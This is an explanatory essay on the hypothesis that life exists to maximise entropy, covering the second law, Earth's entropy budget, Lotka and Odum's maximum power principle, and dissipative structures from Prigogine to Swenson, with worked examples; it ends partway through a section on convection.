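# Entropy maximisation as the purpose of life and intelligence, and what it implies for the future of AI

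## What entropy is, and what it would mean for life to maximise it

The idea that life exists to produce entropy is one of several proposals, dating back to the late nineteenth century, that explain living things by what they do to energy. Organisms turn sunlight, food and fuel, which can drive useful work, into waste heat, which can drive very little. The modest version of the idea is that this is how organisms stay alive. Bolder versions hold that life arose, evolved and became intelligent because it uses up energy faster than lifeless matter does, or even that using up energy is life's purpose. Since 2022, the effective accelerationism movement has extended the argument to AI, whose development it wants to speed up, partly for thermodynamic reasons.

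One current defender of the bold version is Lineweaver (2025), who argues in *Beyond the Second Law* that differences in temperature and chemistry bring living things into existence, that living things then wear those differences away, and that if life has a purpose of its own, it is to produce entropy. Judging that claim requires some physics, because "entropy" has more than one meaning in this literature and the second law of thermodynamics is weaker than people often assume.

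### The basic terms

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system are compatible with what someone can observe of it. Boltzmann's formula is S = k log W, where W is the number of arrangements and k is a constant of nature. Milk molecules have vastly more ways to spread through a whole cup of coffee than to sit together in one drop, so the mixed cup has higher entropy, and further stirring never brings the drop back. The popular translation of entropy as "disorder" often misleads. For example, oil and vinegar look tidier once they have separated, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thermodynamic Asymmetry in Time* lists their separation among the everyday processes in which entropy rises. Zuchowski (2024), in *From Randomness and Entropy to the Arrow of Time*, disputes any strong link between the direction of time and visible disorder.

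Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can still do work. A charged battery can run a fan, but the still air in a room cannot, even though it holds a good deal of energy. Work needs a gradient, which is a difference in temperature, voltage, pressure or chemical composition. Hot tea in a cool room provides a gradient until it cools to room temperature. Dissipation is the irreversible conversion of free energy into heat, as when brakes stop a car. In a steady state, energy flows through a system while its overall properties stay constant, as in a house in winter when the boiler supplies heat exactly as fast as the walls leak it.

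The same house illustrates the entropy production rate, which is how much new entropy a process creates per second. Heat leaving a warm room at a rate F lowers the room's entropy by F/T_hot each second and raises the entropy of the outside air by F/T_cold. The second number is larger, because the same heat has a smaller divisor. Gibbins and Haigh (2020), in *Entropy production rates of the climate*, give the difference as

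entropy production rate = F × (1/T_cold − 1/T_hot),

with temperatures in kelvin, the scale that starts at absolute zero. If 1,000 watts leak from a room at 293 K (20°C) into air at 273 K (0°C), the leak produces 0.25 watts per kelvin of new entropy.

### What the second law says, and what it leaves open

In *Ueber verschiedene für die Anwendung bequeme Formen der Hauptgleichungen der mechanischen Wärmetheorie* (1865), Clausius coined the word "entropy" from the Greek for transformation. He ended by stating that the energy of the universe is constant and that its entropy "tends toward a maximum". The claim about entropy sounds like a statement of nature's goal. Many physicists and philosophers doubt that the universe as a whole has an entropy, and the forms of the second law of thermodynamics used in practice are narrower. The Clausius statement rules out any process whose only effect is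 to transfer heat from a colder body to a hotter one. The Kelvin statement rules out any process whose only effect is to convert heat from a source at a single temperature completely into work.

The modern statement, as Singh and O'Neill (2021), in *The climate system and the second law of thermodynamics*, give it, concerns an isolated system, one that exchanges neither matter nor energy with its surroundings. Its entropy S cannot fall with time:

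dS/dt ≥ 0.

When a system exchanges energy with its surroundings, its entropy changes by the net amount that crosses its boundary plus the amount its internal processes produce. Only the first amount can be negative.

The second law does not set how fast entropy increases. Tea cools within an hour in a mug and over most of a day in a thermos flask, and both are consistent with the law. A fire would release the free energy held by the paper in a library in an hour, but the same paper can also sit there for centuries, surrounded by oxygen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the classical second law compares one equilibrium (a settled state with no net flows) with another, contains no explicit time variable, and does not require a system to reach equilibrium at all. The philosophers Harvey Brown and Jos Uffink proposed a separate law to cover the approach to equilibrium, but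 it doesn't specify how long that takes either.

Lineweaver accepts all this. He compares the second law to a one-way bicycle ride on which the rider may pedal or brake, and he presents his hypothesis that entropy production itself tends to increase as an addition to the law. So anyone who argues that physics makes life or technology speed up the use of energy needs a further principle, such as the disputed maximum entropy production principle, and separate evidence for it.

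The second law allows entropy to fall in one place if it rises by at least as much elsewhere. A refrigerator lowers the entropy of the food inside it and raises the entropy of the kitchen by more, for as long as it has electricity. Organisms do the same with food or sunlight. Evolution can therefore build order without violating the second law, although some people have argued that the law forbids it.

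*Evolution and the second law of thermodynamics* (Bunn, 2009) compares the fall in entropy needed to form life with the entropy that sunlight produces on Earth. It imagines a dead Earth on which every atom of today's living matter floats in the atmosphere as simple gas, then assigns the living matter an entropy of zero, as though each atom had to be in one exact quantum state. Both assumptions grossly overstate the order that life requires, yet the fall in entropy is still only about 10^44 k. Sunlight falling on Earth produces about 3 × 10^37 k every second, enough to offset that fall in less than a year, and life had some four billion years. The second law therefore easily permits life, but that gives no reason to expect it, since sunlight striking bare rock produces entropy too.

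### Earth's entropy budget

How much entropy does the planet produce? Averaged over the globe and over day and night, Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre. The light left the Sun's surface at nearly 5,800 K, and Earth returns the same amount of energy to space as infrared radiation at an effective temperature of about 255 K. The formula for the leaking house gives

240 × (1/255 − 1/5,800) ≈ 0.90 watts per kelvin per square metre.

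This is an underestimate. The radiation from a perfect emitter carries 4/3 as much entropy as the ratio of energy to temperature, because emitting into empty space is irreversible. Including this factor raises the estimate to about 1.20. Singh and O'Neill's one-layer model of the climate gives 1.28, mostly because it also counts reflected sunlight, which arrives in a narrow beam and leaves in all directions. An estimate from satellite data is 1.25.

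Very little of this passes through living things. Photosynthesis generates about 220 terawatts of chemical free energy, according to *Empowering the Earth system by technology* (2020), compared with roughly 1,000 terawatts for the motion of the atmosphere. The planet absorbs some 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. When organisms turn their 220 terawatts back into heat at ordinary surface temperatures, they produce entropy at around 0.0015 watts per kelvin per square metre, about a thousandth of the total, and the same sunlight would have become heat anyway. *Thermodynamic Function of Life* (2009) presents life as one of a set of processes that evolve together to increase entropy production, but even it describes the potential of photosynthesis to produce entropy as small.

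Life might have a larger effect on entropy production by altering the planet, for instance its colour or atmosphere. Gibbins and Haigh tested such changes in a simple climate model. A darker Earth, reflecting 25% of sunlight instead of 30%, produced 4% more entropy. A layer of soot that darkened the planet as much as a forest would have the same effect. An atmosphere that trapped more heat warmed the surface by 5.5 degrees but left the planet's total entropy production unchanged, because the incoming and outgoing radiation stayed practically the same.

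The answer also depends on what one counts as part of the Earth. Gibbins and Haigh's figure for the whole planet, radiation included, is 1,279 to 1,312 milliwatts per kelvin per square metre. Leaving out the exchange of radiation with space, but keeping every process that moves heat around inside the climate, lowers the figure to between 67 and 76. The figure for matter alone, which covers wind, rain, friction and mixing, is 27 to 48. The extra greenhouse warming that left the planetary figure unchanged raised the figure for matter by 29%. A claim that life maximises "the Earth's entropy production" is therefore unclear unless its author specifies which of these figures life is supposed to raise.

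### Four quantities that people confuse

Entropy production also doesn't measure whether energy does any work before it dissipates, which most people would want a theory of life to take into account. Suppose a builder replaces the leaky wall of the house with a perfect heat engine. The Carnot limit caps the engine's output at the fraction (T_hot − T_cold)/T_hot of the heat flow, which is about 68 watts here. If those 68 watts drive a fan outdoors, friction with the air turns them into heat at 273 K. The engine and fan together then produce 0.25 watts per kelvin, exactly what the bare wall produced.

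Kleidon (2023) shows in *Working at the limit* that, in general, once the heat flow and the temperatures at the boundary are fixed, entropy production is the same whether the system does as much work as possible or none. *Earth as a Hybrid Planet* (2017) likewise argues that a planet's total entropy production doesn't measure how much work is done there, so it classifies planets by the free energy they generate.

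Useful power is therefore a different quantity from entropy production, and two other quantities are also discussed. The differences between all four can be shown with an idealised 12-volt battery that has an internal resistance of 0.1 ohm and holds 720,000 joules of free energy in a room at 300 K. Its owner can short-circuit it with a thick wire, connect it to a fan that draws the most power the battery can deliver, or leave it on the shelf.

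| Use of the battery | Time until flat | Entropy production rate | Useful power | Total entropy produced by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short circuit | about 8 minutes | 4.8 W/K | 0 W | 2,400 J/K |
| Fan at maximum power | about 17 minutes | 2.4 W/K | 360 W | 2,400 J/K |
| Left on the shelf | years, through slow leakage | almost 0 | 0 W | 2,400 J/K |

The entropy of the final state, the quantity in Clausius's sentence, is the same for all three, because each ends as the same lukewarm room. The rate of entropy production is highest for the short circuit, which does no useful work. Useful power is highest for the fan, at half the short circuit's rate of entropy production. The fourth quantity, the entropy of possible futures, or causal path entropy, measures how many different futures are open to a system within a set time. It can be highest for the battery left on the shelf, because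 a charged battery may still run a fan, a lamp or a radio, and a flat one runs nothing. Theories on which life maximises different quantities therefore predict different behaviour, and evidence for one may well be evidence against another.

Life does not obviously maximise useful power either. Kleidon (2024), in *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, Life and Earth's Planetary Machinery Revisited*, reports that natural ecosystems typically convert less than 3% of sunlight into chemical energy, though thermodynamics would permit about 18%. He argues that a less direct limit constrains land plants. They take in carbon dioxide and lose water vapour through the same pores, and the atmosphere can carry the vapour away only so fast. This explanation fits the observed link between photosynthesis and evaporation. If it is right, the relevant maximum comes from the motion of air, not from a general drive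 in living matter.

### A rule of inference, and the word "purpose"

Maximum entropy is also the name of a method for reasoning from incomplete information, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957. It has no bearing on whether nature maximises entropy. *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006) gives the usual rule, which is to choose, from all the probability distributions that fit the data, the one with the highest information entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. Someone who knows only that a die has six faces should give each face a probability of one sixth. If they also learn that its long-run average is 4.5, they should shift the probabilities towards the high numbers, but only as far as that average requires. In both cases the person, not the die, maximises entropy, and does so to avoid assuming more than the evidence supports.

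Information entropy and thermodynamic entropy are easily confused because they share a formula, −Σ p log p, apart from the constant k. Norton (2026), in *Claims that information is fundamental are mistaken*, argues that the resemblance is superficial, because the probabilities for a gas track how often a molecule visits each state, while those for a computer memory express someone's ignorance of which state it is stuck in. Physicists in the tradition of Leo Szilard and Rolf Landauer, who tie information to heat dissipation, think the connection runs deeper, and Jaynes used his rule to recover the standard results of statistical physics. Even if they are right, a rule for assigning probabilities is not a goal of the system those probabilities describe.

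"Purpose" also needs a careful definition. Teleology explains a thing by the end it serves, which Aristotle called its "final cause". A tendency is a regular direction of change, such as the cooling of tea. A function is an effect that explains why a part is there, as pumping blood explains hearts. A purpose is an end that something has or pursues, and can fail to reach. The biologist Stanley Salthe treats the three as grades of one thing, but most writers think it takes an argument to get from one to the next. Rivers tend to wear down mountains, for example, but few people would conclude that this is their purpose. Lineweaver's evidence, if it holds up, is likewise evidence of a tendency.

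## Natural selection as competition for energy: Boltzmann to Odum, 1886 to 1955

The oldest scientific version of the idea is based on Darwin's theory of natural selection and assumes neither a purpose in nature nor a new law of physics. In 1922 the American biophysicist Alfred Lotka argued that if organisms compete for energy, and those that obtain and use it best leave the most descendants, then living things as a whole may come to use more energy over time. In 1955 the ecologist Howard Odum and his co-author Richard Pinkerton developed this argument into what ecologists now call the maximum power principle, the claim that selection favours systems that capture and use the most useful energy per second.

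### What organisms compete for

Lotka started from a lecture on the second law that Boltzmann gave to the Imperial Academy of Science in Vienna on 29 May 1886. Boltzmann argued that organisms compete to use the temperature difference between the hot Sun and the cold Earth, and he called this contest "a struggle for entropy". In his view, they do not compete for raw materials, because air, water and soil are abundant. Nor do they compete for energy as such. Every object around them holds plenty of it as heat, but they cannot use that heat because it has already spread out in nearly the most probable way.

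The phrase is confusing because plants have no use for entropy. Boltzmann meant how much entropy can increase as sunlight cools to the Earth's temperature, which a physicist today would express as free energy. In his account, plants spread their leaves to catch sunlight before it cools and use it to drive chemical reactions, and animals then compete for the products. This does not imply that plants speed up the cooling. Boltzmann also distrusted sweeping conclusions about the fate of the universe because he thought they stretched an empirical rule beyond its natural limits.

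The physicist Erwin Schrödinger made a related point in *What Is Life?* (1944). An organism dies if it reaches equilibrium. It avoids this by taking in food, which has low entropy for the energy it carries, and giving off heat and waste. In a steady state, it must give off all the entropy it takes in plus all the entropy it produces. An adult at rest gives off about 100 watts of heat, which in a room at 293 K adds entropy to the surroundings at a rate of roughly 0.34 watts per kelvin. Schrödinger described the organism as feeding on "negative entropy". After physicists objected, he added a note saying that he would have discussed free energy instead if he had been writing for them, but that ordinary readers would have missed the technical meaning of "free".

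Schrödinger's condition requires only that organisms export entropy as fast as they produce it. A sleeping dormouse and a sprinting hare both satisfy it, although the hare produces entropy far faster. The condition therefore explains why organisms must dissipate energy, but gives no reason to think they dissipate as much as they can.

### Lotka's argument

Lotka (1922), in *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution*, argued that natural selection pushes the total flow of energy through living things towards a maximum. Organisms compete for available energy, he reasoned, so selection favours those that are best at directing it towards the survival of their species. This may only move energy from one species to another, as when a new grazer eats grass that an older species used to eat. But selection also preserves organisms that tap a source nothing was using, such as sunlight falling on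 bare rock, and these increase the total.

Living things can then increase the flow of energy in two ways. Where spare matter exists, they can increase their total mass, which increases the flow, other things equal. Where matter is short, they can circulate it faster. American farms at the time produced about 1.37 × 10^14 kilocalories of food a year, enough for some 105 million people. Lotka pointed out that if crops grew twice as fast and farmers harvested twice a year, the land could feed twice as many people with no more crop standing in the fields on an average day.

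He concluded that natural selection tends to make the flow of energy through the living world as large as the constraints allow. Every step of his argument holds only while some matter and available energy remain unused.

Lotka did not think this settled the direction of evolution, because selection can only work on the variants that arise, and nobody knew what governed their supply. He thought that, among so many types of organism, some that enlarged the flow would probably appear sooner or later, but he called his paper preliminary. Bettencourt, a modern supporter, writes in *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution* that the idea "must be true because it follows from the laws of physics". That goes too far, because Lotka's conclusion depends on suitable variants arising and unused energy remaining, and the laws of physics do not guarantee either.

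Lotka's argument does not follow from thermodynamics. In *Elements of Physical Biology*, Lotka (1925) wrote that the survival of the fittest provides information that thermodynamic reasoning cannot, and referred readers to his 1922 paper, *Natural Selection as a Physical Principle*. Thermodynamics treats all mechanisms alike, and Lotka wrote that this "austere virtue of impartiality toward different mechanisms becomes a vice" when the outcome depends on the mechanism. Whether a hawk catches a mouse, for example, depends on eyes, wings and claws.

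Lotka also distinguished his principle from the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald's, which held that nature always takes the path that transforms the most energy in a given time. Lotka said that Ostwald's principle did not hold in general and rested on different grounds from his own. Swenson's later law of maximum entropy production resembles Ostwald's principle more than Lotka's.

Lotka nonetheless came to think it probable that human beings, who speed up the circulation of matter through living things, were unconsciously fulfilling a law of nature. He had earlier raised this only as a question. The Kardashev scale later ranked civilisations by a similar measure, the power they command.

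It is less clear that selection favours energy flow in the first place. According to *Elements of Physical Biology*, a single species perfectly adapted in how it divides its energy between activities would maximise its rate of increase. Lotka illustrated this with a rough budget for a person using 3,000 kilocalories a day, of which 2,500 go on the body's internal work and 100 on increasing the population by 1% a year. Someone who burned an extra 500 kilocalories because of a thin coat would increase the flow of energy without having more descendants. The biologist Leigh Van Valen avoided this difficulty in *Energy and Evolution* by proposing that selection instead maximises "expansive energy", the energy that goes into growth and reproduction. That is easier to defend, but it is also closer to Darwin's original claim, and it does not count energy that an organism merely burns.

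### When energy is scarce

Before the 1922 paper went to press, Lotka received a book by James Johnstone, *The Mechanism of Life*, which reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Johnstone held that life slows the increase of entropy, because plants store energy that would otherwise disperse and natural selection weeds out wasteful activity in animals. Lotka, not fully persuaded, replied that the first animals to appear in a world of plants must have sped up dissipation, and that Johnstone would have to show that plants and animals together had evolved to slow it.

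But Lotka accepted much of the point about thrift. Where the supply of energy is limited, he wrote, the advantage goes to the organism that uses what it captures most economically. Hibernation is a familiar example, since a dormouse that burned fat all winter at its summer rate would starve before spring. Where the supply can expand, Lotka wrote, economy still helps, but between two equally economical species, the one better at tapping unused sources will presumably win.

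By 1925 Lotka was even more cautious. He described two opposing tendencies, one towards capturing more energy and one towards using it sparingly, and found it "difficult to see how any general principle" could determine the balance between them. He still expected species to profit from energy that was going to waste, and he expected humans to capture more sunlight. He was tempted to call this a maximum law, but recalled that the "principle of maximum work" of the chemists Julius Thomsen and Marcellin Berthelot had not survived as a general law. Boltzmann had already explained in his 1886 lecture why that principle was only approximate. The reaction that releases the most heat dominates when it releases much more than the alternatives, but when the difference is small, other products form as well.

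### Odum and Pinkerton's circuit

If selection favours useful power, it should also affect how efficient organisms are. According to *How the Second Law of Thermodynamics Has Informed Ecosystem Ecology* (Chapman, Childers and Vallino, 2016), Odum and Pinkerton extended Lotka's reasoning from organisms to whole ecosystems and argued that systems develop towards the efficiency at which they produce the most power. That efficiency is well below 100%, because fast processes waste more energy than slow ones.

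A simple electrical circuit shows why. A source with voltage V has an internal resistance R_S, which stands for the losses that nobody can avoid in drawing energy from it. The source feeds a load with resistance R_L, which stands for the useful work. The current is V/(R_S + R_L), and the power reaching the load is the square of the current times R_L:

load power = V²R_L/(R_S + R_L)².

If R_L is very large, hardly any current flows. If R_L is very small, plenty of current flows, but almost all the energy turns to heat inside the source. To find the best value between these extremes, differentiate with respect to R_L:

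d(load power)/dR_L = V²(R_S − R_L)/(R_S + R_L)³.

This is positive when R_L < R_S and negative when R_L > R_S, so the load receives the most power when R_L = R_S. The efficiency, R_L/(R_S + R_L), is then 50%. The table gives the results for a 10-volt source with an internal resistance of 5 ohms. Its last column assumes that the source is a battery holding 7,200 joules.

| Load | Total power drawn | Useful power | Efficiency | Useful work before the battery is flat |
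|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ohms (short circuit) | 20 W | 0 W | 0% | 0 J |
| 5 ohms (matched load) | 10 W | 5 W | 50% | 3,600 J |
| 45 ohms (thrifty load) | 2 W | 1.8 W | 90% | 6,480 J |

In the earlier example of the 12-volt battery, the short circuit produces the most entropy but does no useful work. The matched load delivers 5 useful watts, and if that energy is stored, as a growing plant stores energy in its tissues, the circuit produces only a quarter as much entropy. Maximising power is therefore different from maximising entropy production.

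Chapman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that ecosystems maximise power and entropy production together. In the circuit, useful power and dissipation both rise as the load falls from a very high resistance towards 5 ohms, so an ecosystem in the corresponding range could appear to follow both principles. Below 5 ohms, useful power falls while dissipation continues to rise. We cannot tell from an increase in both which of them selection favours, if it favours either.

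The 50% figure depends on the simple relation between voltage and current in this circuit, so it is not universal either. In *What Conditions Make Minimum Entropy Production Equivalent to Maximum Power Production?*, Salamon, Hoffmann and colleagues (2001) analyse a model power plant whose efficiency at maximum power is 1 − √(T_cold/T_hot). With a hot stream at 600 K and surroundings at 300 K, that is about 29%, compared with a Carnot limit of 50%.

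The last column of the table shows that a creature with a private store of 7,200 joules gets 80% more work from it with the thrifty load than with the matched load, provided it can wait an hour instead of 12 minutes. If two creatures share that store, one using the matched load and the other the thrifty load, they drain it at 12 watts and it lasts ten minutes. The creature with the matched load gets 3,000 joules of useful work, and the thrifty one gets 1,080. Scarcity alone therefore does not guarantee that thrift wins, because a rival can take whatever the thrifty creature leaves. Lotka's rule about economy applies most clearly to energy that an organism has already captured and can keep to itself.

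### When maximum power means minimum entropy production

Engineers have argued, sometimes heatedly, that maximising power amounts to *minimising* entropy production, the reverse of what the bolder theories of life would lead one to expect. Salamon and colleagues set out to find when this holds. For a process that ends with its waste heat in the surroundings at temperature T,

free energy spent = useful work + T × entropy produced.

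If the free energy spent is fixed, each extra joule of work means one joule less of waste, so doing the most work also produces the least entropy. This condition holds for a power plant that must burn a set amount of fuel each hour and discard its exhaust into the air.

The equivalence fails once the operator can also choose how much fuel to burn. In the model plant, power is greatest at the highest permitted burn rate, while entropy production is least at the lowest. Salamon and colleagues compare two drivers with five miles to go. One is late for an appointment and will maximise power, and the other is nearly out of petrol and will save fuel. Salamon and colleagues call the first aim "industrialist" and the second "conservationist", labels they borrow from the chemist Avraham Nitzan.

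The answer also depends on what happens to the leftover heat. If a cogeneration plant uses its exhaust to warm homes, less of the free energy is wasted, and the two aims require different operating temperatures even at a fixed burn rate. An organism that can enlarge its food supply resembles the late driver, while one that cannot resembles the power plant on a fixed ration. Lotka's condition about unused energy therefore decides whether growth can continue, and it also helps determine which quantity an organism would do well to maximise.

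Later readers disagree about which quantity Lotka meant. Sciubba (2011), in *What did Lotka really say?*, argues that he consistently meant exergy, the engineers' term for energy available to do work, and that his principle matches a maximum or a minimum of entropy production only under stringent extra conditions. Nielsen and Müller (2023), in *The Entropy of Entropy*, think that in the 1922 papers Lotka mostly counts energy and tends to ignore dissipation. Lotka's wording supports Sciubba on what organisms compete for, since he refers to "available energy" throughout the first paper. But he says there that selection maximises "total energy flux", and he brings up dissipation only in the reply to Johnstone. The 1922 argument therefore gives little support to a law of entropy production.

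### Testing the principle

Ecologists have cited the maximum power principle far more often than they have tested it. Chapman and colleagues reviewed 520 papers that cite either Lotka's first paper of 1922 or Odum and Pinkerton's. They added 246 papers on maximum entropy production and kept only those with a strong emphasis on ecological research, which left 32. They report that neither principle has a widely accepted derivation.

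The most direct evidence for the maximum power principle comes from experiments in which two species compete. In 2008 the ecologist John DeLong examined such experiments and concluded that the principle predicts their outcomes. These experiments suit Lotka's argument because the rivals share a food supply, like the two creatures draining one battery. They support a claim about which competitor wins, but they do not show that whole ecosystems maximise power, let alone entropy production.

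Tests of this kind must also avoid circular reasoning, because the species that drives out its rival will end up with all the energy flowing through the culture, whatever the reason for its success. An experimenter therefore has to measure each species' power separately, before the two compete. The experimenter also has to consider the rival explanation from standard ecological theory, which predicts that when two species depend on one scarce nutrient, the winner is the one that can survive on the lowest concentration of it. That species need not be the one with the highest power. *Thermoeconomics* goes further and argues that the costs and benefits of capturing energy explain the history of life better than any formula derived from the second law.

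The main obstacle to testing the principle is the phrase "compatible with the constraints", whose meaning, Lotka admitted in 1922, remained to be established. If a forest captures less energy than it could, a defender can always suggest that some constraint held it back, so the principle fits any result. It is testable only if someone specifies the constraint in advance. Kleidon's limit on land plants does this, but it does not depend on competition between plants.

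## Life as a way of using up gradients: Prigogine, Schneider and Kay, and Swenson, 1967 to 1994

Lotka and Odum based their argument on competition between living things. From the late 1960s, other scientists looked for a similar tendency in lifeless matter, where a flow of energy can create ordered patterns without genes or natural selection. If those patterns appear because they use up gradients faster, life may have appeared for the same reason.

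In 1967 the Belgian chemist Ilya Prigogine named such patterns dissipative structures. A whirlpool in a bath lasts only while the water drains, whereas a salt crystal keeps its order in a sealed jar. Prigogine's theory of these structures won him the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Order from Disorder Led to Nobel Prize in Chemistry* (1977), perhaps the best-known example is the pattern of Bénard cells that forms in a layer of liquid heated from below and vanishes when the heating stops.

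### How convection cells form

Suppose a thin layer of oil lies between two metal plates, and the bottom plate is hotter than the top one. Oil near the bottom expands, becomes lighter and tends to rise, but viscosity slows it down and it loses heat to the oil around it. If the temperature difference is small, the rising oil cools before it can move far, so the layer stays still and heat crosses it by conduction, from molecule to molecule.

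The Rayleigh number compares the forces that drive the motion with those that resist it:

Ra = g α ΔT h³ / (κ ν).

Here g is the strength of gravity, α is how much the oil expands per degree, ΔT is the temperature difference, h is the depth, κ is how quickly heat spreads through the oil and ν is its viscosity. Above a critical value, buoyancy overcomes the damping effects of viscosity and heat diffusion, and the oil starts to circulate, often in hexagonal cells. In *Life as a Manifestation of the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, Schneider and Kay (1994) reanalysed Peter Silveston's 1957 experiment with silicone oil 7 mm deep and put the critical value at about 1,760.

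Once the cells form, more heat crosses the oil. In still oil, the temperature falls evenly from bottom to top, by about 3 degrees per millimetre if the plates differ by 20 degrees. Circulation evens out the temperature in the middle and leaves nearly all the difference in two thin layers against the plates. If each layer is 1.75 mm thick and takes half the difference, the temperature there falls by about 6 degrees per millimetre, and heat passes between the plates twice as fast. Entropy production also doubles, as long as the plate temperatures don't change.

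Buoyancy, viscosity and heat loss explain all of this. Schneider and Kay, and separately the American theorist Rod Swenson, also claimed that it is an example of a general rule about gradients that applies to ecosystems as well as oil.

### Schneider and Kay's restated second law

Eric Schneider worked at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and James Kay studied ecosystems at the University of Waterloo in Canada. They proposed that systems pushed away from equilibrium "will utilize all avenues available to counter the applied gradients", and that this opposition grows with the gradient. They called this the restated second law. It differs from a principle of maximum entropy production, which they explicitly rejected for convection cells. They held only that entropy production rises with the gradient. They preferred to speak of gradients partly because entropy is hard to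 define far from equilibrium.

They derived their law from a theorem about isolated systems. Removing the internal barriers in such a system one by one leads to the same equilibrium, whatever the order. The theorem concerns only this final state, so it does not imply that a system with energy flowing through it will follow every route towards equilibrium, or take the quickest.

One of their own examples, a toy made of two plastic bottles joined at the neck, shows this gap. Water takes about six minutes to drain from the upper bottle into the lower one, but a slight twist creates a whirlpool that empties the upper bottle in about 11 seconds. The organised flow does use up the gradient faster, but it began only when someone twisted the bottles, not merely because a faster route existed.

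Schneider and Kay suggested that life is another way of reducing the gradient between the Sun and the Earth. They compared organisms to small tornadoes with a memory, their DNA, that lets them restart without waiting for a chance disturbance. They wrote that the second law may be life's Aristotelian "final cause", though they added that it is a necessary but not sufficient condition for life.

Schneider and Kay's theory implies that an ecosystem should capture and degrade more energy as it matures, and less when it is damaged. They compared two tidal marshes in Florida, one of which was about 6 degrees hotter because it received warm water from a power station. The heated marsh had 35% less biomass, took in 18% less carbon and had 69 cycles in its food web, against 142 in the other. These results fit the theory, but a stressed marsh would be expected to shrink anyway. The two marshes respired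 almost the same share of the carbon they took in, 86% in the heated one and 87% in the other.

### Cool forests and dark rocks

Schneider and Kay's main evidence came from surface temperatures. They argued that if several ecosystems receive the same sunlight, the most mature should be the coolest, because it degrades the energy most fully before giving it off again. The NASA scientist Jeffrey Luvall and his colleague H. R. Holbo had flown a heat-sensing scanner over a conifer forest in Oregon, with these results:

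| Site | Surface temperature | Net sunlight absorbed (W/m²) | Share not given off again as infrared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarry | 50.7°C | 718 | 62% |
| Clear-cut | 51.8°C | 799 | 65% |
| Plantation, 25 years old | 29.9°C | 854 | 85% |
| Natural regrowth, 23 years old | 29.4°C | 895 | 86% |
| Forest, 400 years old | 24.7°C | 1,005 | 90% |

The trend is clear, but the old forest also absorbed far more sunlight than the quarry because it was darker. The forest's printed figures are slightly inconsistent, and a lower absorption of 925 watts per square metre would fit the others better. We can separate the effect of colour from that of temperature with the formula for the leaking house, using the Sun's 5,800 K as the hot side and the ground as the cold side. Even with the lower absorption, the forest produces entropy at 2.95 watts per kelvin per square metre, against 2.09 for the quarry. Cooling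 the quarry to the forest's temperature would raise its entropy production by 9%, while darkening it to match the forest, without cooling it, would raise it by 29%.

A car park would therefore produce entropy nearly as fast as the forest. Each square metre of fresh asphalt that absorbed 925 watts at 60°C would produce 2.62 watts per kelvin, about 89% of the forest's figure and a quarter more than the quarry's. The asphalt falls short of the forest only because it releases its heat at a higher temperature. That heat produces most of the missing entropy later, as it cools in the air and leaves for space. Gibbins and Haigh's comparison of forest and soot gave the same result for the whole planet.

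The cooling doesn't require life either. Schneider and Kay reported that plants dissipate less than 1% of their energy through photosynthesis and most of it by evaporating water. Wet soil and ponds also evaporate water. They cited satellite-based estimates that evaporation carried away 70% of the energy absorbed by the Amazon's surface and 2% of the energy absorbed by the Sahara's. But the Sahara has hardly any water to evaporate, and it absorbed slightly more energy than the Amazon.

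A better comparison keeps the place constant. When climate modellers replaced a rainforest with grassland in a simulation, the surface absorbed 9% less energy, and the share that went into evaporation fell from 63% to 48%. So vegetation can change what happens to the sunlight reaching a landscape, but this does not show that forests develop in order to do so, since trees cannot take in carbon dioxide without losing water. *Application of Finite-Time and Control Thermodynamics to Biological Processes at Multiple Scales* proposes nearly the opposite tendency for the same process, ecological succession. It hypothesises that natural selection *minimises* waste heat, meaning heat that an organism gives off without gaining speed or any other benefit.

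### Swenson's law of maximum entropy production

Swenson made a stronger claim in the late 1980s. According to his law of maximum entropy production, a system takes the available path or combination of paths that uses up its gradients and produces entropy fastest under its constraints. Ordered systems, such as convection cells, often produce entropy faster than disordered ones, so Swenson concluded that order arises whenever conditions allow it. He later extended the idea to perception and intelligence. The Swiss Institute (2016) announced a lecture in which he would explain how the law's principles "underlie AI".

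Swenson's law applies to every moment of a process, whereas the maximum entropy production principle applies to the steady state in which the process ends. The two can predict different outcomes. Under Swenson's law, a system is like a walker who always takes the steepest way up and may finish on a foothill, because reaching the highest summit can require going down first. Evidence that a system's final state has the highest possible entropy production therefore does not by itself confirm the law.

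Convection gives some support to both versions. In *The Principle of Maximum Entropy Production in a Simple Model*, Hogg (1992) simulated a convection cell and also a box of cold fluid with a warm patch at the bottom. Just above the threshold for convection, the warm patch dispersed by mixing, which produced entropy faster than conduction would have. The stable pattern in the convection cell was also the one that produced entropy fastest. But two specialists told Hogg that the principle fails well above the threshold, and he knew of no rigorous link between it and the laws of physics.

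Attard (2012), in *Optimising Principle for Non-Equilibrium Phase Transitions and Pattern Formation*, compared calculations with measurements of convection rolls, the long parallel version of the cells. The final width of the rolls depended on whether the fluid had started out still or already rolling, and it was not the width that would give the greatest or the smallest heat flow. This counts against the steady-state principle more than against Swenson's law, because the path that raises entropy fastest also depends on where the system starts. Ecologists have mostly ignored Swenson's version. Chapman and colleagues left it out of their map of the field's history because the studies they reviewed rarely cited it.

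### Fixed voltage and fixed current

Whether a new structure raises entropy production depends on what drives the system. A resistor with a fixed voltage across it gives off heat at the rate V²/R, so lowering its resistance increases the heat. If the current is fixed instead, the rate is I²R, and lowering the resistance reduces the heat.

The same holds for convection. Suppose still oil carries 10 watts between plates at 320 K and 300 K, producing entropy at 2.1 milliwatts per kelvin, and convection cells then form and halve the resistance to heat flow. If thermostats hold both plates at their temperatures, the flow rises to 20 watts and entropy production doubles to 4.2 milliwatts per kelvin. If a heater instead supplies a fixed 10 watts, the cells still form, but the bottom plate cools to 310 K and entropy production falls to 1.1. *Comparison of Entropy Production Rates in Two Different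 Types of Self-organized Flows* (Kawazura and Yoshida, 2011) derived both outcomes from a circuit model. The physicist David Lyon, whom John Baez quotes in notes on the wiki nLab, described the same pattern in experiments with metal spheres in a thick liquid. Electrical forces always moved the spheres in ways that lowered the resistance, whether the experimenters fixed the voltage or the current.

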